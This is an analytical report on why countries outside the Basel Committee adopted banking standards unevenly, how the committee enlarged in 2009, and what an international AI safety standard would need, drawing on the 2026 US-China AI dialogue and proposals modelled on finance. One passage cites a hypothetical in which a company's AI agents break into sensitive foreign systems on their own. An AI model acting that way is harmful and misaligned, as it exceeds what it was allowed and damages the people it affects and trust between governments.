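The statistics are only suggestive, and Jones and Zeitz present them as "proofs of concept". They ran more than thirty of these tests and accepted results at a 10% threshold, at which about three would pass by chance. The Basel II result for banks abroad is significant only at that threshold. A large credit market may also be a proxy for other factors, such as a richer government or a more experienced central bank.

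### Complexity, staff and missing ratings

Jones and Zeitz's main explanation is that the newer standards are too complex for many supervisors to apply. For example, Basel III's countercyclical buffer requires banks to hold more capital when lending is growing dangerously fast. The supervisor has to tell a credit bubble from healthy growth, which is especially hard in a country where few people had bank loans ten years earlier. Banks' own risk models raise a similar problem, because the supervisor needs both staff who can find faults in a bank's calculations and the authority to withdraw its permission to use the model.

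In a survey by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, supervisors from emerging and developing countries said their main constraint was a shortage of skilled staff. These supervisors know their own offices, but they also stand to gain from bigger budgets. Jones and Zeitz's tests did not confirm the shortage, perhaps because the staff numbers were unreliable. China reported 16,546 supervisors and New Zealand 7. A head count also doesn't measure how many supervisors understand a risk model.

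Only 16 of the 100 jurisdictions had the Basel III leverage ratio in 2018, and four more had a leverage rule of their own. Complexity does not explain the low number, since the ratio is one of the simplest rules in Basel III. Part of the reason is that the EU at the time only required banks to report the ratio.

Many countries also lack the institutions that the standards depend on. Basel II's standard method for credit risk uses ratings of borrowers, but many non-members have no local rating agency, and the global agencies rate only the largest companies. An unrated loan gets much the same risk weight as under Basel I, so the supervisor would have to write and enforce a more complicated rule that produced nearly the same capital requirement. Missing ratings also make banks' internal models harder to check, because supervisors often compare a bank's own estimates with an agency's.

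Banks' interests are the last part of the explanation. Large banks may gain from rules that let them use internal models, and they have lobbied for such rules in Brazil, India and South Africa. Non-members where a few banks held most of the assets were more likely to permit internal models. Smaller banks have more to lose from Basel II and III, but regulators can exempt them and still apply the standards to other banks.

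The cost of raising capital seems to have mattered less. More than a third of Africa's national regulators already required more capital than Basel II or III. In a 2011 World Bank survey, only 15% of non-member regulators thought Basel II had significantly changed how much capital their banks held. If adoption barely changed capital levels, any gain in safety had to come from other changes.

### Mock compliance in Thailand

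A country can publish every Basel component and still have weak banks. Andrew Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of how East Asian countries adopted international standards, shows why some might adopt them only on paper. According to Jones and Zeitz's summary of his findings, powerful families in Thailand and Malaysia owned banks that lent heavily to businesses connected with them, and these banks strongly resisted disclosure rules that would have revealed the loans.

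Suppose a family's bank has 8 of capital and 100 of company loans, so its ratio is exactly 8%. It has lent 20 of the 100 to the family's property company, which can repay only 14. An honest valuation would work like this:

1. The bank records a loss of 6 on the loan.
2. Its capital falls from 8 to 2 and its loans from 100 to 94.
3. Its ratio falls to 2 ÷ 94, or 2.1%.

The bank can avoid this by lending the property company enough to pay the interest on its old loan. The old loan then looks healthy, and the bank reports a ratio close to 8%. The bank is subject to the same capital rule as an honest bank, but it overstates the value of the loan. A supervisor who corrects that value must make a powerful family put in more money or lose its bank.

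Mock compliance can therefore be more attractive than open refusal. As long as the bank does not disclose who ultimately receives its loans, the family can keep borrowing and the government can protect its reputation until the borrowers fail.

Governments can start enforcing a rule they once neglected. Walter, whose work Jones and Zeitz also summarise, describes how Chinese officials who benefited from directing bank loans opposed Basel I. China began implementing it in earnest only after the Asian financial crisis alerted the country's leaders to the risks. State-owned banks later championed Basel II because it helped them attract foreign investors and expand abroad.

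### When selective adoption makes sense

Non-members have good reasons to leave out parts of the standards. The committee wrote them for internationally active banks, and many non-members have few or none. A supervisor with a small staff may protect depositors better by checking whether banks have recognised their bad loans than by studying a model of trading risk. But a World Bank report cited by Jones and Zeitz found that some small or poor countries did not think through the options and adopted rules that were too complex for their banks.

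Countries that omit part of the Basel standards often replace it with a simpler rule. In 2018, 54 of the 100 jurisdictions had Basel's liquidity coverage ratio and another 27 had liquidity rules of their own. One Asian country, for example, required banks to hold liquid assets worth at least 20% of certain liabilities. A supervisor can check that from a balance sheet, whereas the Basel ratio also requires estimates of how much money would leave the bank in a crisis.

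A country still using Basel I is not necessarily lax, because it may set a stricter capital minimum. Of the 30 jurisdictions still under Basel I, 17 required more than 8%, with minimums between 9% and 15%. A bank with 100 of company loans needs 12 of capital under Basel I if the local minimum is 12%, compared with 10.5 under Basel III with an 8% minimum and the 2.5% conservation buffer. The Basel III bank may still be safer because more of its capital must be shareholders' money.

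Selective adoption is harder to defend when a country adopts a risky part of the standards without the part that limits the risk. The clearest case is adopting internal models without the leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of total assets regardless of the risk weights the models produce. If a bank has assets of 100 and its model gives them an average risk weight of 20%, the 8% rule requires only 1.6 of capital, but the leverage ratio requires 3. The leverage ratio is the stricter rule whenever the average weight is below 37.5%, because 37.5% × 8% = 3%.

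Of the 60 jurisdictions in the Basel III group, 40 allowed banks to use internal models for at least one risk. Of those 40, 24 in Europe had an older form of floor under the models' results, six outside Europe had the leverage ratio, and ten had neither. Hohl and colleagues recommend that countries that allow models adopt one of these protections.

Exemptions for market risk are harder to judge. Of the 30 Basel I jurisdictions, 26 required no capital for it, which is reasonable if local banks hardly trade. But Hohl and colleagues warn that a bank can trade actively while recording the securities outside its trading book, in which case the exemption hides the risk.

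Regulators are mostly content with their adaptations. In the 2020 survey, about 45% of those who had adapted the standards thought doing so had significantly or materially helped the stability of their banks, and none reported harm. However, fewer than a quarter had assessed whether their approach worked, and each regulator decided for itself what "effective" meant. These answers are reasonable evidence that tailored rules save supervisors time, but very weak evidence that they prevent bank failures.

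### Internal models and the crisis of 2007 to 2009

The countries that kept their rules simple avoided a part of Basel II that worked badly in the countries that wrote it. Under Basel II's advanced method for credit risk, a bank estimates three numbers for each loan:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed at default

If a company owes a bank 100, has a 2% chance of defaulting and would leave 45% of the debt unpaid, the expected loss is 0.9. If the bank instead estimates 1% and 30%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.3. Basel II used such estimates to calculate how much capital the bank needed for a very bad year, and lower estimates generally meant less capital. This gave the bank a reason to choose favourable numbers, and it could do so because it knew its loans and its model better than the supervisor did.

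Before Basel II took effect, the committee tested it and found that capital requirements for the largest banks in member countries would fall by close to 30% in some cases, according to Jones and Zeitz. Hohl and colleagues write that the crisis revealed how several banks had gamed the rules. Some used their models to underestimate credit risk. Others exploited rules that required different amounts of capital for similar risks, depending on whether the bank recorded them as loans or as trading positions.

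Basel II is only partly to blame, because the committee did not agree on it until 2004. Basel I's crude weights required no more capital for a riskier company loan than for a safer one, which had already encouraged banks to package and sell the safer loans and keep the riskier ones. Models gave banks a more sophisticated way to take advantage of the capital rules.

### Capital since the crisis

*Bank Regulation and Supervision Ten Years after the Global Financial Crisis* (Anginer, Bertay and colleagues, 2019) used a World Bank survey of regulators in 160 jurisdictions to see what changed after the crisis. In rich OECD countries, banks' average capital rose from 14.6% of risk-weighted assets in 2010 to 18.7% in 2016. In developing countries there was no statistically significant change, possibly because their banks started with more capital.

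Some of the improvement in the rich countries' capital ratios came from a fall in risk-weighted assets, the denominator. A bank with 6 of capital, 100 of total assets and 50 of risk-weighted assets has a weighted ratio of 12%. If its risk-weighted assets fall to 40, that ratio rises to 15% without the bank raising any money. Its plain ratio, of capital to total assets, is still 6%. The higher weighted ratio may reflect a real improvement if the bank has moved into safer assets, but not if it has only changed the model it uses to calculate risk weights. Anginer and colleagues found that plain ratios rose less than weighted ones, and that risk-weighted assets fell most as a share of total assets at the largest banks. In countries that had suffered a crisis, plain ratios showed no statistically significant improvement.

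Some countries also loosened their definition of capital, although Basel III was meant to tighten it. A larger share of countries than before let banks count instruments that mix debt and shares, or gains from revaluing assets, as tier 1 capital. Such instruments may not absorb losses when a bank needs them to. Using data on more than 20,000 banks in 158 countries, Anginer and colleagues found that a higher capital ratio went with a larger reduction in a bank's risk when more of the capital was of high quality. The link was also stronger where regulators defined that capital strictly.

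This study supports the basic idea behind the standards, that banks with more real capital are less likely to fail, but it doesn't show that adopting the standards gave banks more real capital. Other policies changed at the same time, and some may have worked against the standards. The number of surveyed countries with formal deposit insurance rose from 86 to 115. Deposit insurance protects savers but gives them less reason to avoid a risky bank. Supervision also became more complex, but the number and training of supervisors did not keep up.

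The largest banks had an average leverage ratio of 6.1% in 2024, about twice the Basel minimum, according to Investment Executive. The average was 5% in Europe, 5.8% in the Americas and 6.9% elsewhere. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) describes their capital and leverage ratios as stable at the end of June 2025. But these banks are internationally active, so their ratios are weak evidence about a savings bank in a country with no seat on the committee.

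Countries that apply Basel III only to banks above a certain size could provide a better test. A researcher could compare banks just above that size with banks just below it, before and after the rules changed. Both groups would face the same economy and government, unlike banks in different countries. But bank failures are rare, so the comparison would probably have to rely on warning signs such as bad loans and falling capital.

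### Could uniform rules make banks fail together?

Roberta Romano argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that common rules can be dangerous even if countries adopt them properly, because they can make banks fail together. If the committee gives some type of asset too low a risk weight, banks in every country that follows the standard have a reason to buy it. When the asset loses value, they all take losses at once, and each has to sell to other banks that are in the same trouble.

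Suppose ten countries each regulate their banks, and any set of rules has a 10% chance of containing a disastrous mistake.

| | One common rule | Ten independent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of countries in crisis | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one crisis | 10% | 65% |
| Chance that all ten have a crisis | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

When countries have different bank rules, a crisis in at least one of them is much more likely, but a crisis in all of them at once is almost impossible. Most people would prefer this, because the healthy countries can lend to the one in crisis and buy its banks' assets. Different rules also let regulators compare results and learn which rules work.

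The calculation overstates the benefit of diversity in two ways. It assumes that a crisis stays in the country where it starts, but Herstatt's spread to others. It also assumes that countries acting alone would write rules as good as the common one. If each fears losing business to the others, all ten may set low capital requirements, and their mistakes would then no longer be independent. The committee set out to solve this problem in 1988.

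A common minimum also leaves room for differences, since any country can require more. In the 2018 survey, 42 of the 100 jurisdictions set a minimum ratio above the Basel figure for at least some of their banks. But this only partly answers Romano, because raising the minimum from 8% to 12% requires banks to hold more capital without changing which assets the rules favour. For example, a bank that needs no capital for government bonds at 8% still needs none at 12%.

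Romano's objection applies most to the risk weights, because they steer banks towards particular assets. It applies less to the leverage ratio, which requires the same capital for every asset and so gives banks no reason to crowd into one of them. But the leverage ratio discourages banks from holding safe assets, which is why the committee preferred risk weights in 1988. Using both rules limits the damage from a mistake in either.

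Countries outside the committee have adopted the standards unevenly, which already provides some of the variety Romano wants. A country that keeps Basel I with a high minimum, a simple liquidity rule and no internal models will not repeat a mistake in Basel III's models. Yet much of this variety is accidental. Jones and Zeitz, citing Romano, note that copying international practice can also protect a regulator from blame after a crisis. A cautious official may therefore prefer to risk a mistake that other regulators share than to risk making one alone.

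## Why the committee admitted new members in 2009 and what changed

In 2008 the Basel Committee had only 13 member countries, its 12 founders and Spain, although supervisors in more than 100 other countries used at least its first capital standard. In March and June 2009 it invited 14 more jurisdictions to join, many of which had followed its rules for years without any say in writing them.

### How the crisis weakened the founders' case

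Emerging economies had asked for a larger role before, with little success. In November 2000 experts from eleven of them formed a group to offer an alternative to the views of the G7 and the committee. Their 2001 report criticised their countries' lack of representation but had little impact. While the committee was negotiating Basel II, a group of Asia-Pacific central banks suggested creating a rival body, an "Asian Basel". Andrew Crockett, who ran the BIS until 2003, helped prevent this through personal diplomacy.

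According to Andrew Walter's *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting* (2019), the committee had often defended its narrow membership by pointing out that its members' banks dominated international finance. That argument became much harder to make after the crisis of 2007 to 2009, which began in those banks under the supervision of the authorities that had written the rules. Emerging economies suffered in the recession that followed, so the dominance of Western banks became a reason for outsiders to want a say in the rules. In 2011 the committee's departing secretary general accepted that regulators had the wrong agenda before the crisis (Wood, *Q&A*).

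Chey (2016), in *Changing Global Financial Governance*, argues that the founders also needed help from emerging economies, which had become too large for anyone to manage the crisis effectively without their cooperation. In November 2008 the United States invited the leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and emerging economies, to Washington for their first summit. The leaders called on the main standard-setting bodies to review their membership. Emerging economies had been growing for years without gaining seats in Basel, so the crisis probably explains the timing better than their growth does.

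### Two rounds of invitations

The Basel Committee agreed on the first seven invitations at its meeting on 10 and 11 March 2009 and announced seven more on 10 June (Basel Committee, 2009).

| Date | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2009 | Twelve founders and Spain | 13 |
| March 2009 | Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico, Russia | 20 |
| June 2009 | Argentina, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey | 27 |
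| 2014 | European Union | 28 |

The date of the last entry comes from Wikipedia's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, which records an enlargement in 2014 but doesn't name the EU. *Basel Committee*, a page by the German financial regulator BaFin, lists the committee's members as 27 states and the EU. The European Central Bank took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, which may explain the timing. The EU's seat differs from the others because several EU countries also have their own seats. The EU's seat gives the remaining EU countries an indirect voice, since EU law sets capital rules for them too.

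Other financial bodies made similar changes in 2009. Investment Executive reported that the Financial Stability Forum, which coordinated financial regulators, decided in March to invite all the G20 countries that were not yet members. The G20 soon turned the forum into the Financial Stability Board. CPSS's *Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems broadens its membership* (2009) records that nine more central banks joined the BIS's payments committee by July. The Basel Committee's enlargement was therefore part of a wider political decision, rather than the result of its own review of who applied its standards well.

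### How the committee chose them

By June, every G20 country without a seat had received one, as had Hong Kong and Singapore, two financial centres outside the G20. The committee's secretary general later said in American Banker's *Basel III point man answers critics of the capital rules* that it had made sense to align the membership with the G20.

This rule favoured large economies, even those with small banking systems. In 2018 credit to households and companies was 23% of GDP in Argentina, compared with 205% in China, according to Walter. Helping to write the committee's standards did not guarantee a seat. Of the seven outside supervisors in the drafting group for the 1997 Core Principles, those of China, Hong Kong, Mexico and Russia joined the committee in 2009, but those of Chile, the Czech Republic and Thailand did not.

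The first round is less clear-cut. *Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia join Basel Committee*, a trade-press report, presented it partly as recognition for economies outside the West that were leading in Basel II. APRA, Australia's bank regulator, took its invitation as a sign that other countries thought highly of Australian regulation. A good record may therefore have helped a country join in March rather than June, but it could not win a seat for a small economy with no major financial centre.

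Many of the new members had already been using Basel rules for years. India adopted Basel I in 1992 and began adopting Basel II in 2007. Chinese regulators had often translated Basel standards directly into new Chinese rules. Membership gave these countries a chance to influence the next standard, which the committee was already writing.

### Who shaped Basel III?

The committee published the main Basel III package in December 2010, 18 months after the second round of invitations. Duvvuri Subbarao, who headed India's central bank from 2008 to 2013, later complained that rich countries settled deals among themselves and then presented them at the formal meeting for approval. He wrote that emerging markets had "a vote but not a voice". The committee decides by consensus, but his point was that the new members were asked to agree too late to change the text.

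Subbarao had lost an argument over capital ratios. India had told the committee that higher ratios would hurt growth in emerging economies, and Basel III raised them anyway. His predecessor, Y. V. Reddy, also complained of North American and European domination, but his complaint is weaker evidence because he left office in 2008, before India had a seat. N. S. Vishwanathan, a later deputy governor, disputed both men's criticisms in 2017 and said that others were starting to hear emerging countries' views "to an extent".

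China's regulator seems to have wanted something different from the same negotiation. Chao Xi (2016), in *Why Has Basel III Become Hard Law for China*, explains that government agencies and state-owned companies controlled the banks the regulator was supposed to oversee. The regulator pushed for rules it favoured in the Basel III talks so that it could enforce them at home by citing China's international commitments. Japan's finance ministry had used the 1988 accord in much the same way. Xi's account does not show that China changed the Basel III text, because several older members also wanted tougher rules.

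According to Walter, the main arguments over Basel III in 2009 and 2010 were between the United States and Europe, and concerned capital and liquidity. An emerging country had its best chance of influencing the outcome when it could find allies on one side. For example, new risk weights could have made trade finance, the bank credit and guarantees that support imports and exports, more expensive. Emerging members objected, and so did development banks and European members. The committee's decision eased their concerns.

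Emerging members also helped to stop the committee from requiring banks to hold capital against their own government's bonds, a change it considered after the crisis. National supervisors can give these bonds a risk weight of zero when they are in the local currency, so banks need no capital against them. A 20% weight would have required capital equal to 1.6% of the bonds' value, and banks might have demanded higher interest from the government. Rich members opposed the change too, and in December 2017 the committee announced that it had found no consensus, which left the zero weight in place.

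Writing a rule is harder than blocking one. Much of the drafting happens in technical groups, and the committee's two main policy bodies had 20 of these in 2019. The committee does not publish the groups' membership, but some emerging-country officials told Walter that they had no place in groups discussing matters important to them. Officials from one country said they could not take a full part in some discussions because they lacked detailed data on individual banks.

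China has invested heavily in overcoming these disadvantages. Officials from other countries told Walter that China's influence in Basel had grown since 2009, though it did not yet match that of the United States or the major European members. *Tailoring for Development*, by Gruin, Knaack and Xu, also describes a growing Chinese influence on financial rules, which may affect what policymakers in developing countries can do. In 2016, however, China's official newspaper, the People's Daily, said that the country's financial industry had mainly followed international standards in the past.

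### Did the entrants implement faster?

Some new members at first went further than the committee required. Knaack (2017), in *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance*, found that China's banking rules were stricter than Basel III and that China was applying them ahead of the international timetable. He attributes this mainly to domestic groups that, unusually, shared an interest in improving China's international reputation. Low adjustment costs and rivalry between political factions also helped. Walter, in *The political economy of post crisis regulatory response*, describes two founding members, the United States and Switzerland, as also exceeding the committee's requirements.

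By May 2019 China looked much slower. In his later report, Walter counted how many of 19 Basel standards each member had not begun to adopt on schedule, and found China and Mexico furthest behind. The nine members he classed as emerging economies were slower on average than the richer ones, but about as slow as the United States and faster than Australia.

Knaack's and Walter's findings about China are compatible. Knaack wrote about an early period and about rules that served China's domestic aims. Walter's count gives every standard equal weight, including some on derivatives that matter little in many emerging markets. Since then, the United States, the EU and Britain have all delayed parts of the final Basel III package, so the founders' record is not consistently better than the new members'.

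The new members adopted much more of Basel III than countries outside the committee did. By the end of 2016 the committee had reviewed every member's capital rules, whereas 59 of the 100 non-members surveyed in 2015 had adopted no part of the new standard. But the new members also had larger economies, and many had banks abroad, which made a country more likely to adopt the standards even without joining the committee. Membership may have added only a little to their adoption of the standards.

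The reviews led some entrants to change their rules. India and Turkey reported that the reviewers' findings were part of the reason for their changes, and South Africa's central bank called the reviewers' input "a key driver" of its improvements.

A good review did not protect a supervisor from pressure from its own government. India's central bank received a compliant grade in 2015 and set some capital requirements above the Basel minimum. The state owned about 70% of the banking sector, and bad loans at its banks were rising. When the central bank stopped some weak banks from making new loans, the government objected that the restrictions were holding back lending and growth. The central bank's governor, Urjit Patel, resigned in December 2018, three weeks after a well-publicised meeting with the government. The dispute was mostly about the central bank's own decisions rather than the Basel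 standards, but the same officials had to enforce those standards.

### Did a larger committee agree more slowly?

More members mean more possible objections, and every major decision needs consensus. The dates do not show a clear slowdown:

| Standard | Start | Agreed text | Time | Member jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | American–British proposal, January 1987 | July 1988 | 1½ years | 12 |
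| Basel II | First proposal, June 1999 | June 2004 | 5 years | 12 or 13 |
| Basel III, main package | Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | December 2010 | 2¼ years | 13, rising to 27 |
| Basel III, final revisions | Work on calculating requirements, 2011 | December 2017 | At least 6 years | 27, then 28 |

The committee finished the main part of Basel III in less than half the time it had needed for Basel II, although it doubled in size along the way. The starting points are not strictly comparable, and the standards differ greatly in length, but urgency seems to have mattered more than the committee's size. In 2010 governments had just rescued their banks and wanted quick results. The final revisions came later, when the pressure had eased and the remaining questions were more technical.

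The larger committee also published more standards. By Walter's count, the number published each year peaked in 2014 and was still above the pre-crisis level in 2018, though this does not measure the quality of the committee's decisions. In *From Failure to Failure*, Lall (2011) argues that Basel III met much the same fate as Basel II, which regulators abandoned before they had fully applied it. If he is right, quick agreement did not solve the underlying problem.

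The new members may have slowed the committee less than expected for a group of their size, because they rarely acted as a bloc. India worried about growth, while China's regulator wanted more authority over the country's banks. Many emerging countries also shared interests with some founding members because banks dominated their financial systems, as in continental Europe.

### Shared authority or co-option

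Nout Wellink, the Dutch central banker who chaired the committee in 2009, expected enlargement to strengthen banking rules worldwide. He also told reporters that it would "help enhance the global reach and acceptance of our standards", as Investment Executive reported. That second reason suggests co-option, in which a group admits potential rivals so that they will support rules it still controls.

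There is a good case for this view. According to Walter's summary, Chey is among the researchers who found that Western countries still dominated regulatory agreements and put their own concerns about stability ahead of emerging countries' development. Jones and Knaack (2018), in *The Future of Global Financial Regulation*, likewise conclude that standards still tended to follow advanced economies' priorities. The committee's new chairs still came from Western Europe up to 2019. Membership also made open opposition more awkward, since a government could no longer blame a failed standard entirely on foreigners.

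Yet most of the entrants' officials whom Walter interviewed in 2019 were fairly satisfied, including some who wanted more influence. They valued learning from more experienced supervisors and being able to watch for trouble in American and European banks that might spread to their own. Some of these benefits depended on the same Western dominance that limited the entrants' influence. Indonesian officials, for instance, thought that discussing subjects well beyond their country's immediate needs could help them prepare for later problems. No entrant had withdrawn or threatened to, and none had set up a rival committee.

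One weakness of these interviews is that the officials gained status and contacts from attending the meetings, so they probably had more reason to value membership than the banks or borrowers affected by the rules. Still, the dispute over government bonds shows that the new members could join with others to block a proposal. Co-option describes the change best in 2009 and 2010, when the new members joined a negotiation already under way. It describes China's later role less well, because the founders could not count on China to follow their lead as its banks and expertise grew.

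### What remained for outsiders

According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*, the 28 member jurisdictions account for 90% of the world's banking assets. Most countries still have no seat. Their main way to communicate with the committee is the Basel Consultative Group, where it discusses its work with supervisors from non-member countries, regional groups and international institutions. In 2019 a regulator from Dubai and the committee's deputy secretary general co-chaired the group. Chile, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates also had observer status on the committee itself.

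Consultation is weaker than membership because outsiders cannot hold up a decision. Some emerging-country officials told Walter that the regional consultative groups attached to the Basel bodies mostly passed information outwards. An Oxford policy brief from the Global Economic Governance Programme called for the Basel Consultative Group to at least include low- and lower-middle-income countries. It also called for the committee to make its standards easier to adapt from the start, instead of leaving each small supervisor to work out what to omit.

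A task force at the Center for Global Development, an American research institute, proposed giving countries outside the G20 temporary seats in rotation, as the UN Security Council does. Some officials from the larger emerging members supported this. But when Walter asked such officials about inviting their neighbours, most preferred the existing arrangement. A small committee gives its members more status and better access to experienced colleagues, so the new members had reasons to keep others out.

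### Russia's empty entry

Russia had been a critical but committed member. Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of its central bank, said in 2015 that the Basel standards were a basis for Russian banks to work within the global financial system. The central bank's reply to the committee's March 2016 review of Russia's capital rules called the review a valuable opportunity to refine them. In 2018 Nabiullina argued that Western sanctions were no reason for Russian banks to be less stable.

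Russia last updated its implementation data in September 2021, five months before it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion probably explains why the updates stopped, although the Basel Committee's notice gives no reason. In December 2025 the committee still listed Russia among its 28 jurisdictions. The committee has scheduled reviews of the other members' leverage and risk-weighting rules up to 2030, but none for Russia. It tracks adoption with information that members supply themselves, so it has little information on adoption by a member that stops reporting.

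## Who could write a common AI safety standard and what it would measure

The countries that wrote the 1988 capital accord were home to the banks that dominated international finance, and their supervisors could all calculate a bank's capital from its accounts. A common AI safety standard would likewise need founding members that are home to the dominant AI companies. It would also need something to measure, which is much harder to find for AI safety than it was for banks.

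### Where the frontier developers are

The United States has OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China has DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Britain has a weaker claim to be a frontier AI state, because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither company's models are among the most capable.

A founding group could therefore be as small as two countries, but it would be hard to leave China out. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Donald Trump claimed in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China by at least a year, and that some people put the lead at two. This was a boast, but even if he was right, Chinese developers would reach the current American level within about two years, and a standard without China would not cover them.

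The American–British agreement of January 1987 shows that two countries can start a wider standard. But those two already weighted bank assets in similar ways and both worried about competition from Japan, whereas the United States and China are each other's main competitor.

### The safety institutes and the G7

The body that most resembles the early Basel Committee is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until December 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network, which does not include China, brings together government specialists who test advanced models and compare their methods, partly through joint tests.

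Bank supervisors could order a bank to raise capital, but most of the network's members cannot stop a company from releasing a model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that the American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no mandate to demand reports of AI incidents or to enforce anything, and that the government shifted its focus in 2025 towards standards and innovation. The EU has more power. Its AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents.

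The G7 began its Hiroshima process under Japan's presidency in 2023, and that October published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In the code, the G7 asks developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but sets no minimum that a model must meet. Companies can report on their own compliance through the OECD. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) counted the process among early efforts to build consensus, and found little international work on oversight or certification.

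| | Members | Powers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | None of its own; members' powers vary | Shared testing methods and joint tests |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7 countries and the EU | None over companies | Principles, a code of conduct and company reports |
| US–China dialogue | The US and China | Whatever the two governments agree to do | An agreement to set up an incident channel |

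The network has the expertise and the G7 has a text, but only the dialogue includes both leading countries.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The US-China dialogue on AI grew out of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' regular economic consultations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. The Basel Committee, by contrast, consisted of specialists from the start. Trade negotiators can make political bargains more easily than specialists, but they are less likely to settle how to test a model.

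After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to the talks as a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

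They also had not said what counted as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why this matters. If an American company's AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese systems by themselves, it would be unclear how Washington could convince Beijing that the attack was not deliberate.

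Expectations for the next exchange, in November, were higher. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, published an October commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. It expected the two sides to discuss which incidents to report and how quickly, as well as common categories and grades of risk, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. Common risk grades would have been the beginning of a standard. Bessent said in a speech that he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

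The known results are much smaller. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese account in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

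UDN reported that the officials' own session would follow on 27 November. By early December, neither government seems to have published any result from it or confirmed that it took place. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, so the subject was evidently still open.

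The dialogue could still become more useful, since the Basel Committee also spent years exchanging information before it set a minimum capital standard. But the political obstacles are large. Trump said of sharing with China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Straits Times preview, thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

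### The White House accord

Trump also signed a domestic AI agreement that September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Like the accord, Basel standards are not legally binding, but they are commitments between states, which write them into rules that bind their banks. The United States is the only government that signed the accord. It promised nothing to any other country, so no foreign government can complain if a company ignores its auditor. A new American developer is free not to sign, and DeepSeek is not a party.

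The accord could still help an international standard indirectly. If the auditors develop a common way to examine developers, the American government would have a tested method to propose to other governments.

### Proposals that borrow from finance

Several proposals for an international AI body model it on finance, but they borrow different parts. Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions, one each to build scientific consensus, set standards, spread access to AI and do safety research. They compare the standard-setter with the bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy, and with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The FATF sets rules against money laundering, reviews how countries apply them and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses. Ho and colleagues expect the main difficulties to be persuading countries to take part and keeping the standards up to date.

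*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. A country would qualify if its own regulator enforced the agreed minimum standards, so foreign inspectors would not need access to developers' secrets. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products and chips with uncertified countries.

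Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might also have to enforce these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Normally each country hopes that others will enforce a rule. With this requirement, a country that quietly traded with an uncertified neighbour would risk its own access to the market, so countries would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. The Basel Committee has never had such a power. In banking, the EU's equivalence decisions come closest.

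They thought a few states might have to start alone and admit others later, as the Basel Committee did. They also expected civilian rules to be easier to agree on than military ones. But the one reported agreement on AI from the Shenzhen meeting concerned military decisions. It was an oral understanding, which is much easier to reach than an inspection system.

Wagman's May 2026 proposal is also modeled on the FATF. Other work draws directly on Basel, including a case study on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In January 2024 the Basel Committee's chair, Pablo Hernández de Cos, appealed to governments to cooperate on AI.

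Mehta borrows the contents of Basel III as well as the committee's structure. His plan covers models that developers use internally, which may be more capable than anything they have released. National bodies would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures, and send them to experts who could act on them. Developers would face tighter controls as their models became riskier. He maps six features of bank regulation onto AI:

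| Bank regulation | Mehta's AI counterpart | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Safeguards that increase with a model's risk | No full equivalent |
| Surcharge for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important developers | The EU's category of models with systemic risk |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when AI advances quickly | No equivalent |
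| Public disclosure | Published computing use, test results and incident counts | Some EU duties and voluntary company reports |
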